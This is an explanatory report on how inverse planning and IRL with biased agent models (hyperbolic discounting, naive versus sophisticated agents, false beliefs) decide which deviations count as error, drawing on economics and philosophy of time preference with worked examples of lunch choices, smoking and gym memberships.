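# How inverse planning with biased agent models decides which deviations count as error

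## What inverse planning is and what it means to call a choice an error

Inverse planning infers what a person wants from what they do. It uses a model of how people plan, which gives the probability of each action for someone with particular wants and beliefs. The researcher uses this model to infer which wants and beliefs would explain the observed actions. Machine learning researchers call the same method inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and structural estimation in economics is closely related.

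People plan imperfectly, so the model has to account for their lapses. Researchers usually treat these as random. A biased agent model instead includes specific causes, such as giving extra weight to the present, looking only a few steps ahead, or believing something false. With such a model, a researcher can conclude that someone wants a thing she seldom chooses. That conclusion depends on which features of her behaviour the model's builder decided to treat as expressing a preference and which as errors.

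### From choices to utilities

A utility function, which IRL papers call a reward function, assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that are better for the agent. Most actions matter mainly for what they lead to. Walking down a street, for example, is usually a way to get somewhere, so a model of choice has to account for later outcomes. The standard tool is the Markov decision process, which specifies the situations an agent can be in, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and the rewards or penalties along the way. The value of an action is its immediate utility plus the utility the agent can expect afterward.

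*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) models a figure that moves from square to square through a maze. Each step carries a penalty of one unit (√2 for a diagonal step) until the figure reaches its goal, so the best plan is the shortest path.

Nobody follows the best plan every time, and the models allow for this with softmax noise. The agent takes each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected utility:

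P(action) ∝ exp(α × expected utility)

The parameter α (some papers write β) sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as α approaches infinity, the probability that it picks the best action approaches 1. With α = 1 and two options whose utilities differ by 2.2, the agent picks the better one about nine times in ten.

Bayes' rule turns this around. If the planning model gives the probability of the actions for each possible goal, then

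P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

where the last term is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a stranger prefers a café or a donut shop, and that either preference would take the stranger to the preferred place nine times in ten. One visit to the café raises the probability of a café preference from 0.5 to 0.9, and a second visit raises it to about 0.99. The same rule works when the unknown is a whole utility function, although the range of candidates is then much larger.

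When an agent plans several steps ahead, small details of its path can be evidence about its goal. Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants displays of a figure moving through a maze. In one display, the figure walked around a wall that had a gap in it. Participants quickly thought it less likely that the figure was heading for the goal it could have reached sooner through the gap, and the inverse planning model gave much the same probabilities.

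### Random noise and systematic mistakes

Whether a model counts an action as noise depends on what other explanations the model allows. Baker and colleagues open with a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. They compare several models of her. In the simplest, an agent has one fixed goal, so the only available explanation is that she pursues it very noisily and the detour is a random departure from what she wants. Another model lets goals change, so she may have changed her mind. A third lets an agent have errands on the way to a final goal, so she may have just posted a letter. In these last two models, the same movements are evidence of what she wants.

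Most work on IRL stays close to the simplest assumption, that people choose optimally apart from random noise. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) object that people depart from optimal choice systematically. Their example is a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets smoking. They point out that a model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still fail to identify what the person values.

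Noise cannot repair the inference. Suppose the smoker chooses each day whether to smoke, and smokes on 19 days out of 20. Under the softmax rule, the more frequent option always has the higher utility, for any positive α. The model must therefore give smoking the higher utility, by ln 19 (about 2.9) divided by α. A researcher who assumes a noisier smoker (a smaller α) will infer a larger gap, but no positive α reverses its sign. Observing her for longer makes the problem worse, because each further day of smoking adds to the evidence that she prefers to smoke. The only possible sign of her wish to quit is the occasional day without a cigarette, which the model treats as chance.

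*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2022 theoretical result by Skalse and Abate that a researcher who assumes the wrong model of behaviour will almost always infer the wrong reward function. Even with unlimited data, the softmax assumption leads to the right optimal behaviour only if the person takes the best action most often, and the smoker doesn't if she is right about herself.

Softmax noise is a poor model of limited thinking. An agent that follows the softmax rule exactly has to know the exact value of every action and then choose at random, with probabilities set by those values. For this reason, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) denies that the rule captures the bounded rationality of humans.

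The assumption is still common, however. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train language models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026), they typically fix one noise parameter for all judgements, which amounts to assuming that every judgement is equally reliable. Horter and colleagues instead have a second language model estimate how likely each judgement is to reflect a cognitive bias, and they give suspect judgements less weight.

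One of their examples is the Linda problem, in which people read a description of a politically active woman and then judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This judgment is wrong under probability theory because two things together can never be more probable than one of them alone, but no comparable rule determines whether a person should smoke.

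*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first assumes a demonstrator who is optimal up to noise, then allows for one who is slightly mistaken about the task's objective. In the second case, the learned reward inherits the demonstrator's mistake, and more demonstrations of the same sort do not remove it.

### Where biased agent models came from

Biased agent models draw on work in three fields, where researchers had different purposes. Baker and colleagues wanted to explain how people understand one another's behaviour. They assumed that observers expect others to pursue their goals more or less efficiently, given what those others believe, and that observers use this expectation to work back from people's actions to what they want. Such a theory succeeds if it matches the judgements of human observers, even if those observers are wrong about what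 the agent wants.

IRL developed in engineering. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior", so optimality was part of the definition. They found that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, and proposed heuristics for picking one. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead inferred a probability distribution over reward functions from prior knowledge and the observed actions.

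The idea of inconsistent choice came from economics. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who chooses the best plan for future consumption today but can revise it later. He showed that when the weight on a future pleasure depends on how far off it is, the person will generally depart from the plan even if nothing unexpected happens. Only a constant discount rate avoids this conflict. One of his examples is a person who decides to quit smoking after the weekend. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, built on this work by modeling a consumer who discounts steeply over short delays and less steeply over long ones. The consumer foresees the conflict, and so has a reason to put money where it is hard to reach. Laibson treats the consumer as a series of selves, one for each period, who play a game against each other.

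Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman give an example of the resulting reversal in the slides that accompany the 2016 paper. A person with hyperbolic discounting (a weight of 1/(1+kd) on a reward at delay d) prefers $80 on day 8 to $70 on day 7 when asked on day 0, but takes the $70 on day 7.

Evans's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, and then the 2016 paper by Evans and colleagues combined these lines of work. Both model an agent with false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, and infer its utilities, beliefs and biases jointly. In one example, a person eats at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, and the model assigns a probability of more than half to the person preferring the café.

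The economists' discounting kept much the same mathematics when it entered these models, but its interpretation changed. Strotz treated time inconsistency as a fact about what people want at different dates. He held that there is "nothing patently irrational" about a person in conflict with himself over time, although he thought that a rational person would take the conflict into account when planning. The 2016 paper puts time inconsistency under the heading "Deviations from optimality", treating it as a fault in how people pursue what they want.

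### What "error" means, and what prediction leaves open

In these models, a deviation is a departure from the optimal agent, which is the agent that remains when the builder removes every modelled deviation. In the 2016 paper, this agent knows all the relevant facts and does not discount the future. It still chooses with softmax noise, so it sometimes takes the worse option.

From here on, "error" means a deviation that helps predict behaviour but that the researcher leaves out when interpreting the inferred utility function as what the agent wants. Whether a deviation counts as error depends on how the researcher treats it, so the person need not have made a mistake, regret the choice or be inclined to choose differently on reflection. Softmax noise is the clearest example, because a researcher needs it to fit the data and nobody considers it part of what the person wants. A strong pull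 towards the present also counts whenever the model has a separate discounting component and the researcher reports only the utilities.

A biased agent model thus predicts what a person will do, and one of its components describes what the person wants. These two functions have different standards of success. To forecast the next action, Baker and colleagues average over all the goals the person might have, weighting each by its probability given past actions. The whole model produces the forecast, and the goal is only an intermediate step. Two explanations that lead to the same actions therefore contribute the same forecast, even if they attribute very different wants to the person.

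Take the smoker again, and suppose that a model with hyperbolic discounting predicts her better than a model with noise alone. It might, for instance, anticipate that she will pay in advance for a course to help her stop, and that she will light a cigarette on the way home from it. That would be good evidence that her choices combine a high value on being free of cigarettes with a heavy weight on whatever is immediate. One researcher may then say that she wants to quit and that the weight on the present gets in her way. A second may accept every number in the model and say that she wants both things, health in the long run and relief now, and that the discounting describes how much she wants each at a given moment. They make identical predictions. The warning that Evans and colleagues attach to models without biases, that good prediction may fail to identify what a person values, therefore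 applies to their own model as well. (Whether some other kind of behaviour could decide between the two researchers is a further problem.)

Evans and colleagues want to infer the utility function as well as forecast behaviour. In their slides they describe it as the enduring cause of behaviour, which should carry over to new circumstances, and they hope that systems that infer it could help people overcome their biases. Such a system would help the smoker keep cigarettes out of reach if it treated her discounting as an error, but would help her buy them if it treated the discounting as a preference. The word "preference" does not settle which reading is right, because researchers define it for their own purposes. Evans adopts a technical definition in the thesis and distinguishes a person's actual preferences from informed ones.

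Researchers have built algorithms for many departures from optimal choice. This report considers three that *Supervised Reward Inference* lists: hyperbolic discounting, myopia (planning only a limited number of steps ahead) and false beliefs. The 2016 paper models discounting and false beliefs, and myopia comes from other work. Perhaps not all three should count as errors. A person who walks to a noodle shop without knowing that it has closed would probably agree that the walk was a mistake, while a smoker may defend the cigarette. For each deviation, we need to ask what a researcher leaves out of the account of a person's wants by treating it as error, and what reasons there are for leaving it out. We also need to ask whether any behaviour could have shown that the decision to treat it as error was right, and whether someone who reads only the published result can tell that the researcher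 made that decision.

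## How the agent model divides behaviour into preference and error

Evans and colleagues build the agent in their 2016 paper in stages, starting with an optimal agent, then adding hyperbolic discounting, then uncertainty about the world. Each addition gives a researcher another way to explain a choice without assuming that the person wanted what she chose.

### Expected utility with a delay counter

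The optimal agent follows the softmax rule. The expected utility of taking action a in situation s is

EU(s, a) = U(s, a) + E[EU(s′, a′)]

Here U(s, a) is the immediate utility of the action, s′ is the next situation, and a′ is what the agent will do there. E is the average over possible next situations and actions, weighted by their probabilities. The agent has to predict its second step to evaluate its first, predict its third to evaluate its second, and so on until the episode ends. The optimal agent predicts its own later choices correctly.

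Discounting needs a counter, d, for the number of steps between now and the moment the agent is thinking about:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

The constant k sets how steeply the agent discounts. With k = 0, the divisor is always 1, and the equation reduces to the one for the optimal agent. With k = 1, a reward one step away counts for half its utility, and a reward four steps away counts for a fifth.

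The counter d rises only while the agent is planning and returns to 0 whenever it acts, so the steepest part of the discount curve always falls on the next few steps. This is why the discounted value of the $70 overtook that of the $80 on day 7, although neither utility had changed.

### Naive and sophisticated agents

The second equation leaves open what the agent assumes about a′, its own next action. Evans and colleagues allow two assumptions, following a distinction that they credit to the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin. If C is the agent's choice rule, then

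- the naive agent predicts a′ from C(s′, d + 1)
- the sophisticated agent predicts a′ from C(s′, 0)

The naive agent expects to weigh the options later as it weighs them now, from a distance. The sophisticated agent knows that when it reaches s′, that moment will be the present and the counter will be 0. Changing one argument in the short program that Evans and colleagues print for the naive agent would turn it into the sophisticated one.

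An invented example shows how much depends on that line. A woman with k = 1 sets out for lunch. A donut gives her +10 on arrival and −6 one step later, when she feels ill. A vegetarian café gives her +2 on arrival and +8 one step later. She can reach the donut shop in four steps. The café is six steps away if she walks past the donut shop, and seven if she takes a detour that avoids it. (Evans and colleagues also give each restaurant an immediate and a delayed utility, so that the model can represent an option that is especially tempting when it is near.)

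At the start, the donut is worth 10/5 − 6/6 = 1.00 to her. The café is worth 2/7 + 8/8 = 1.29 by the direct route and 2/8 + 8/9 = 1.14 by the detour. The values change as she approaches the shop:

| Where she stands | Donut | Café, past the shop | Café, by the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1.14 |
| Two steps before the shop | 1.83 | 1.73 | – |
| One step before the shop | 3.0 | 2.1 | – |
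| Without discounting | 4 | 10 | 10 |

Without softmax noise, a naive agent takes the direct route because she expects to reach the café, which she values at 1.29. Two steps before the donut shop, she comes to value the donut more than the café, and she goes in. A sophisticated agent foresees that the direct route would end with a donut, which is worth only 1.00 to her when she chooses her route, so she takes the detour, which is worth 1.14.

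Evans and colleagues describe the same pair of paths. Their naive agent, Alice, heads for the café and ends up with a donut, while their sophisticated agent, Beth, takes a longer route. Their map also has a second branch of the donut shop, slightly nearer to the start. That branch makes Alice's path informative, because she would have gone there if she had wanted a donut from the beginning.

If the detour is closed, the sophisticated woman can no longer get to the café without giving in on the way, so she sets out for the donut shop at once. To an observer, she looks like someone who wants a donut. Evans and colleagues similarly conclude that, without the longer route, Beth would go straight to the nearer donut branch unless she valued the café enough to resist. Under this model, a trip to the donut shop can be weak evidence of a preference for donuts.

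Without discounting, the donut totals 10 − 6 = 4 and the café totals 2 + 8 = 10. A researcher who takes these totals as the agent's preferences will conclude that the agent wants the café, whether she gave in at the shop, took the detour, or went straight for the donut because the detour was closed.

### Beliefs, and the agent as five components

The last stage replaces full knowledge with a belief, p(s), which gives a probability to each way the world might be. When the agent makes an observation o, it revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

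p(s | o) ∝ p(s) × p(o | s)

The agent then averages expected utility over the situations it still considers possible. It can start out misinformed, but it never reasons badly about what it sees. The model has no component for a person who ignores evidence or believes what she would like to be true. The researcher would have to fit her behaviour using an odd starting belief, more noise or a different utility function.

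The complete agent is a list of five components:

θ = (p(s), U, Y, k, α)

Y is the agent's type, which can be non-discounting, naive or sophisticated. The researcher infers all five together from the observed actions:

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

Evans and colleagues use a prior, P(θ), that treats the components of θ as independent and makes every value within a fixed range equally likely. They restrict each continuous component to a limited set of values and compute the probability of every combination.

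The result is a joint distribution, which shows which values go together as well as how probable each one is. In the lunch example, suppose a researcher sees the woman take the detour and knows everything about her except the café's delayed utility, v. The detour makes sense for a sophisticated agent only under two conditions. She must value the café by the detour above the donut, or she would have gone for the donut. This requires 2/8 + v/9 > 1.00, so v must be above 6.75. She must also expect to give in on the direct route, or she could have walked past the shop. This requires 2/4 + v/5 < 3.0, so v must be below 12.5.

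If the researcher does not know k either, the limits change with k. With v = 16, the woman resists the donut at k = 1 but gives in at k = 2, so the detour fits a stronger liking for the café if she also discounts more steeply. With v = 8 and k below about 0.44, she would not have needed the detour. Evans and colleagues report this pattern for Beth's path, which their model explains best when the café's utility and the discount rate are in balance. Their plot of the result covers k from 0 to 2 and café utilities from about 4 to 16. The model's estimate of how much Beth likes the café thus depends on its estimate of how steeply she discounts.

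Alice's path has a similar explanation. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donut, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donut. Otherwise the model can explain her path only with a very high level of noise.

### Why only U counts as preference

Bayes' rule treats the five components alike. Each has a prior and affects the probability of the actions, and the rule updates all five together from the data. The calculation does not label U as what the person wants or the other four as sources of error.

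Evans and colleagues draw that distinction when they interpret the result. They write that hyperbolic discounting makes choices differ from those of "a rational agent with identical preferences". Two agents can have identical preferences and different discounting only if discounting is not part of preference. They also describe people who watch such behaviour as inferring the agent's "undiscounted preferences". Evans makes the division explicit in the abstract of his thesis. He writes that a person's choices depend on beliefs and plans as well as preferences, and he treats time inconsistency as a problem of planning.

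The optimal agent makes the same division visible:

| Component | What it sets | Its value in the optimal agent |
|---|---|---|
| p(s) | what the agent believes at the start | complete and correct |
| U | how good each outcome is | unchanged |
| Y | whether it discounts and foresees its own choices | non-discounting |
| k | how steeply it discounts | no effect |
| α | how reliably it takes the better action | unchanged |

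In the model, only U describes her preferences. The other four components, including the noise that the optimal agent also has, explain why she did not act on those preferences.

To read discounting as part of what a person wants, as the second researcher did with the smoker, define a new quantity,

V(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd)

and call it how much the person now wants to have the outcome after a delay of d. U and k enter the equation for expected utility only through this quotient. Replacing the quotient with V therefore changes no prediction and no probability in the joint distribution.

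It does change the description of the woman at lunch, who on this second account wants the café more at the start (1.29 against 1.00) and the donut more when she is one step from the shop (3.0 against 2.1). There is no further fact about which she wants overall unless the researcher adds the assumption that her preferences are the ones she would have if rewards counted equally at every delay. That assumption is part of the 2016 model's definition of the optimal agent and is not inferred from any observed action.

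The answer would depend on the assumption even if she were standing at the doors of two adjacent restaurants. With k = 1, the donut would be worth 10 − 6/2 = 7 and the café 2 + 8/2 = 6, so she would choose the donut. Without discounting, her feelings one step later count in full, so the donut totals 4 and the café 10, and the café still comes first.

A modeller could also have included the temptation in U. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, a later online book by Evans, Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, discusses Fred, a smoker who knows the health risks and has tried several times to quit. The book considers whether Fred might have a passing false belief that smoking is good for him, but rejects this explanation because his cravings alter his "desires or wants" and give him no evidence about the world.

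If cravings alter what Fred wants, it seems natural to include them in U. U assigns utilities to situations and actions, and a modeller can treat "standing near the shop with a craving" as a separate situation in which walking on is unpleasant. Beth's detour would then be the optimal way to avoid an unpleasant walk and would contain no error. Evans and colleagues instead keep the utilities of the two restaurants fixed from one step to the next, so only k can represent the pull of the nearby donut.

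### Three lunches and a late piece of work

The most striking result in the 2016 paper comes from three lunches by the same person, each on a different map. A road is closed in the first episode, and the third has a new donut branch. The person eats at a donut shop in the first and third episodes. In the second, she takes Beth's long route and eats at the café.

After these three episodes, the model of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 (plus or minus 0.05) that she prefers the café, although she chose the donut twice. "Prefers" here means that the café gives her more total utility when immediate and delayed utility both count at full weight. A model without time inconsistency infers the opposite preference. It has to treat her long walk to the café as noise, and because it then represents her choices as noisy, its predictions of her next lunches are vague.

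The two models differ on the second episode. A sophisticated agent who wants the café has a reason to take the long route when it is open and may settle for a donut when it is not, so a café preference can explain all three lunches. An agent who wants donuts has no reason to take the detour, but under the biased model it could still be due to chance, and how likely that is depends on the prior for α. Evans and colleagues report that the probability of a café preference rises above 0.59 as they make high noise less likely in the prior.

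The figure is modest in any case. If the model started with even odds between the two restaurants, three lunches have moved them to about 1.4 to 1, which leaves considerable doubt about this particular person. (When Evans and colleagues put the same three episodes to human subjects, a small majority also chose the café.)

The discounting component plays a larger role in a second example, about procrastination. In the online book, a person has ten days to do a piece of work. The work costs 1 unit on the day she does it, and she receives a reward R the following day. Each day of waiting reduces the reward by 0.1. She waits until the last possible day and then does the work.

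An optimal agent who cares enough to do the work would do it on the first day, since waiting only reduces the reward. A naive discounter can put it off until the last day. With R = 4 and k = 2, two of the values that the book's model considers, working today is worth −1 + 4/3 = 0.33, while working tomorrow seems worth −1/3 + 3.9/5 = 0.45, so she waits. The comparison comes out the same way each morning until the last day, when she can no longer put the work off. By then the reward has shrunk to 3.2, and working is worth −1 + 3.2/3 = 0.07, which is slightly better than nothing, so she does it.

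One model assumes that a person is optimal, while another allows her to be either optimal or a naive discounter. With two days left, it is almost certain under the first model that she does not care about the task, and the probability that she will do it at the last minute is 0.005. Under the second, that probability is about 0.2. Once she has done the work, the first model can fit her behaviour only if she values the reward highly and her choices are extremely noisy. Under the second, the estimate of the reward rises and the estimate of the noise hardly changes.

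The discounting component helps predict behaviour here, since people do leave work until the last day and the optimal model all but rules this out. It also changes what the researcher concludes about her wants, because each day she waits is now weaker evidence that she puts a low value on the reward. Slides by Evans and colleagues give the example of a person who promises a friend comments on a paper and never delivers them. With either kind of model, the researcher infers that the person puts a low value on helping, but the inferred value is higher if the model allows for discounting, because the researcher can then attribute part of the failure to k and only the rest to low concern for the friend.

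### The model removes steady impatience too

Evans and colleagues call the deviation "temporal inconsistency", and their examples all involve plans that someone abandons or protects against temptation. But their optimal agent does not discount at all, so they remove more than what causes the inconsistency.

As Strotz showed, a constant discount rate produces no inconsistency. Under this exponential discounting, each further step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by the same factor. Crawford (2012), in *Behavioural Economics*, presents this as the standard economic model of choice over time and illustrates its consistency with an example. Someone who prefers 10 units of utility now to 15 next week must also prefer 10 units in 25 weeks to 15 in 26 weeks, because she discounts every week of delay at the same rate.

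Suppose the woman at lunch discounts exponentially, so that each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.75. At the start, the donut is worth 1.74 to her and the café 1.42. One step before the donut shop, the values are 4.13 and 3.38. The donut is worth 1.22 times as much as the café at both points. She sets out for the donut and eats it, and she would make the same choice at every point on the way, so she has no use for a detour around the shop. Her undiscounted totals are still 4 for the donut and 10 for the café, so the optimal agent's standard implies that she too wants the café.

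None of the agent types in the 2016 model fits her. They are an agent that does not discount, a naive hyperbolic discounter and a sophisticated one. If inference assigns her to the non-discounting type, the donut must have a higher total utility than the café to account for her lunches, and her impatience appears in U as a taste for donuts. If it assigns her to a hyperbolic type, her impatience goes into k, and the researcher drops it. The assignment depends on the priors and on what else she does. In either case, the researcher cannot report that she likes both foods as much as U indicates and prefers to have good things sooner.

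One chapter of the online book adds both exponential and hyperbolic discounting to the agent. In the book's treatment of inferring preferences and biases together, however, the only discounting component is the hyperbolic k, and the model labelled "Optimal" has a discount rate of zero.

Leaving out steady discounting makes little practical difference for a walk to lunch. Few people have a steady discount rate high enough to care whether a meal comes a minute later, and omitting a component close to zero keeps the calculation small. The omission matters much more over longer periods. Someone who discounts the future at a steady 3 per cent a year gives a benefit 40 years away about 0.31 of its full weight, while the optimal agent of the 2016 paper gives it full weight. If she smokes, a researcher who corrected only her inconsistency would weight her health in 40 years at 0.31. A researcher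 who followed the 2016 model would weight it more than three times as heavily, overruling a view of the future that she holds consistently.

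## Discounting counted as error

Researchers who leave k out of the account of what a person wants treat it as a mistake both to abandon plans when only the date has changed and to care less about later rewards. A hyperbolic discounter does both, but a person can do either without the other. Someone who discounts at a steady rate cares less about later rewards but never abandons a plan just because the date has changed. A perfectly patient person may abandon plans often if she is bad at imagining far-off outcomes.

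Economists who study inconsistent choice have mostly objected to breaking plans, not to steady impatience. They usually call the plan-breaking pattern "present bias". Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, use "present-focused preferences" instead, because "bias" implies that the behaviour is a mistake before anyone has argued that it is.

### The long-run criterion

Most of these economists give an immediate reward a weight of 1 and a reward at delay d a weight of β × δ^d. The factor δ discounts steadily, compounding with every period. The factor β, which is below 1, applies once to every delayed reward, so only β can make a person change her mind as a reward gets close. The long-run criterion judges her choices with β set to 1 and δ unchanged. O'Donoghue and Rabin first made the case for this standard in 1999 and restated it in *Present Bias* (2015).

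Suppose the immediate effort of exercise has a value of −6 and its later benefit a value of 8, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. Exercising tomorrow is worth 0.5 × (8 − 6) = 1 to her, while exercising today is worth 0.5 × 8 − 6 = −2, so every day she would like to rest today and exercise tomorrow. She wants to exercise on any given Tuesday until that day arrives, and then she prefers to rest. Defenders of the long-run criterion treat the longer-lasting preference as the better guide to her interests.

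The criterion does not always agree with the optimal agent in the 2016 paper by Evans and colleagues. Suppose the woman at lunch has some β below 1 and a δ of 0.75 per step. With β set to 1, she ranks the donut first, as the steady discounter does, so by the long-run criterion she is right to want it. The 2016 optimal agent ranks the café first. The donut and the café tie under steady discounting when

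10 − 6δ = 2δ² + 8δ³

which happens at a δ of about 0.79. Above that figure both standards favour the café. Below it, only the undiscounted standard does.

O'Donoghue and Rabin calculate that if someone cared 1 per cent less about each day than the day before it, a year's delay would reduce a reward to 0.026 of its value. They consider it obvious that nobody discounts this steeply, and conclude that any noticeable impatience over a few days must come from present bias (β). But if the donut and the café stand for choices whose consequences are years apart, rather than for a lunch, someone with an ordinary steady discount rate can fall below the threshold. At 3 per cent a year, a reward's weight drops to 0.79 in about eight years.

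Evans and colleagues could reply that their agent discounts hyperbolically, with no δ. A hyperbolic discounter gives almost equal weight to distant rewards one step apart. With k = 1, the weights at delays of 100 and 101 differ by about 1 per cent. The agent's long-run view is therefore close to no discounting, and the two standards nearly coincide for this agent. But this agreement follows from the curve the modellers chose. A researcher who fitted both β and δ might find a person who breaks her plans and also discounts steadily, and the long-run criterion would remove only the plan-breaking.

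### Commitment and regret

People sometimes restrict their own later options, which is the main behavioural evidence that they see their impulses as mistakes. In one of several studies of this that Ericson and Laibson review, Schilbach offered payments to rickshaw drivers in India, a group with a high level of drinking. About a third of the drivers chose payments that required a test showing no alcohol in their blood over unconditional payments, even though this choice cost them about 10 per cent of their daily income for a week.

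In a study by Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002), one section of a class had evenly spaced deadlines, and another chose its own deadlines at the start of the semester, with financial penalties attached. About two-thirds of the students set themselves binding deadlines. Their work was worse, on average, than that of the section with evenly spaced deadlines. One interpretation is that the students knew they would procrastinate but underestimated how much. Ericson and Laibson point out that the students may also have given up some performance in this class to keep time free for other things, in which case their later deadlines were not a mistake.

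In the typical experiment, participants accept a commitment that restricts their later choices if it is free, but most will not pay for it. They may still be present-biased, because a naive person does not foresee the bias and so sees no reason to guard against it. Augenblick and Rabin (2018) estimated a β of about 0.8 from people's choices about unpleasant work, while the same people's predictions of their own behaviour implied a β near 1. Demand for commitment is therefore evidence about people who already distrust their later choices. A researcher who also counts other people's discounting as error does so without their agreement.

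Even a costly commitment has other explanations. Someone may pay to avoid temptation because resisting it is unpleasant, just as she would pay to avoid a noisy room. In Toussaert (2018), participants chose between reading a story and doing a task for pay. About a third preferred to have the story removed as an option, yet most of them expected to do the task even if the story was available. They seem to have wanted to avoid being tempted, rather than to stop themselves from choosing the story. On this account, the person's discounting contains no error, and her dislike of being tempted belongs in U with the other things she cares about.

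O'Donoghue and Rabin add that some apparent commitments come from false predictions. People who buy snacks in small packages, although large ones are cheaper per unit, may be protecting themselves from overeating, or they may expect each time that they will not want much.

People's complaints about themselves have a similar weakness. In a study of retirement saving by Choi and colleagues (2002), 68 of every 100 workers said that they saved too little. Of these, 24 planned to save more within two months, but only 3 did so within four months. The workers' behaviour did not match their stated view of their own good, although forgetting may account for some of the gap. But regret also comes at a particular moment, usually after the pleasure has gone and while the harm remains. When the woman at lunch feels ill, the donut's +10 is in the past and she is experiencing its −6, so she will wish that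 she had not eaten it. Yet if her only alternative had been no lunch, worth 0, eating the donut would have been the better choice by the undiscounted standard, because its total is +4.

### Whether the plan should overrule the choice

A smoker flushes her cigarettes down the toilet in the morning and buys more at night. Under the long-run criterion, the morning choice determines what is better for her. Ericson and Laibson contrast this with a criterion that Bernheim and Rangel proposed in 2009, which requires welfare assessments to rest on a person's choices and never overrule any of them. The woman at lunch favours the café at the start of her walk and the donut one step from the shop, so a researcher using this second criterion would report that her choices do not rank the two. If the café's delayed utility were 16 instead of 8, she would favour the café at every point on the walk, and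 the criterion would rank it first.

The dispute, which Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018) discuss further, is about what gives the planner her authority. She is calmer and has no stake in the next few minutes, but she decides for someone whose hunger or craving she does not feel, and she may give it too little weight. A defender can rightly answer that someone who has tried to quit smoking many times knows very well what a craving is like and still wants to quit, but this answer is poor for a first-time dieter. Beshears and colleagues (2008) object to the choice-based criterion more generally. They argue that a person's actual interests can differ from the preferences that would explain her actions, so a researcher needs other ways to identify those interests.

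O'Donoghue and Rabin concede that economists have no agreed criterion. They recommend that researchers state their standard and check whether their conclusions hold under another. An early alternative was to treat the person at each date as a separate individual and call an outcome better only if it is better for at least one of these individuals and worse for none. O'Donoghue and Rabin say that this test and the long-run criterion often lead to the same conclusions. They expect the long-run criterion to become accepted as the best single criterion.

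None of this supports the claim that caring less about later rewards is a mistake. Philosophers have defended that claim by arguing that a pain is no less bad because it comes later. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, shows how hard it is to apply this principle consistently. He imagines waking in hospital, unable to remember whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it later today. He would hope that the surgery was the ten hours yesterday. Few people would call this irrational, although he is hoping for a life with more pain in it. If it is reasonable to care whether a pain is past or future, a critic of bias towards the near cannot simply say that timing never matters.

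The critic can reply that nobody can change the past, so a preference for having pains behind us rarely leads us to choose more of them, whereas bias towards the near does lead people to choose more pain, or less pleasure, over their whole lives. This difference is real, but it shows an error only if people ought to care about the total over a life, which someone who favours the near may deny.

Parfit also gives a reason for caring less about the distant future. He argues that what matters in survival is psychological connection through, for example, memory, intention and character. These connections weaken over the decades, and he thinks a person may rationally care less about a future self to whom she is less closely connected. This is some defence for a smoker who steadily discounts her health in 40 years, but not for the woman one step from the donut shop, who will have the same character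 and intentions when she feels ill a few minutes later. The steep part of the hyperbolic curve, which causes the reversals, is therefore harder to defend than the slow decline over a lifetime, but dropping k removes both.

### Three policies that could all be called optimal

Even if a researcher accepts that the discount curve describes how a person values the future, more than one policy can count as best for someone with that curve. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example. A person can buy a gym membership, at a utility of −1, or go home, at 0. If she buys it, she can then exercise, at −16, and afterwards enjoy the benefits, at +30, or she can go home without exercising, at 0. She weights a reward at delay t by 1/(1 + t).

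At the start, buying the membership and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home. Once she has the membership, the fee is in the past and the exercise is immediate, so exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1 and going home is better. Besides the naive and sophisticated agents, Skalse and Abate define a resolute agent, who sticks to whatever plan was best at the start.

| Policy | At the start | At the gym | Value of the result, seen from the start |
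|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | buys | exercises | 1 |
| Naive | buys | goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | goes home | – | 0 |

Skalse and Abate prove that the three policies coincide, and are optimal in the ordinary sense, when an agent discounts exponentially. The usual definition of "optimal" therefore gives no reason to prefer any of them under other forms of discounting. The resolute agent gets the best result as judged from the start, but she needs some reason to let that initial judgment decide what she does later. The sophisticated agent does as well as she can without being able to commit herself in advance. Judged by the resolute policy, she has missed a benefit. But a modeller could as easily call her choice correct and treat the resolute agent's visit to the gym as the deviation, since the resolute agent exercises when her own discount curve makes going home worth more.

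The naive agent is the easiest to criticise. She pays for a membership she never uses. This outcome is worse than going straight home when judged from the start, and no better when judged from the gym. Her mistake is a false prediction about herself, which a critic can point out without deciding how much the future should count. Real gym members make similar mistakes. Ericson and Laibson cite DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), who found people choosing flat-fee contracts that cost them about $17 per expected visit when they could have paid $10 a visit. The people Acland and Levy (2015) surveyed overestimated their future attendance by one to two visits a week.

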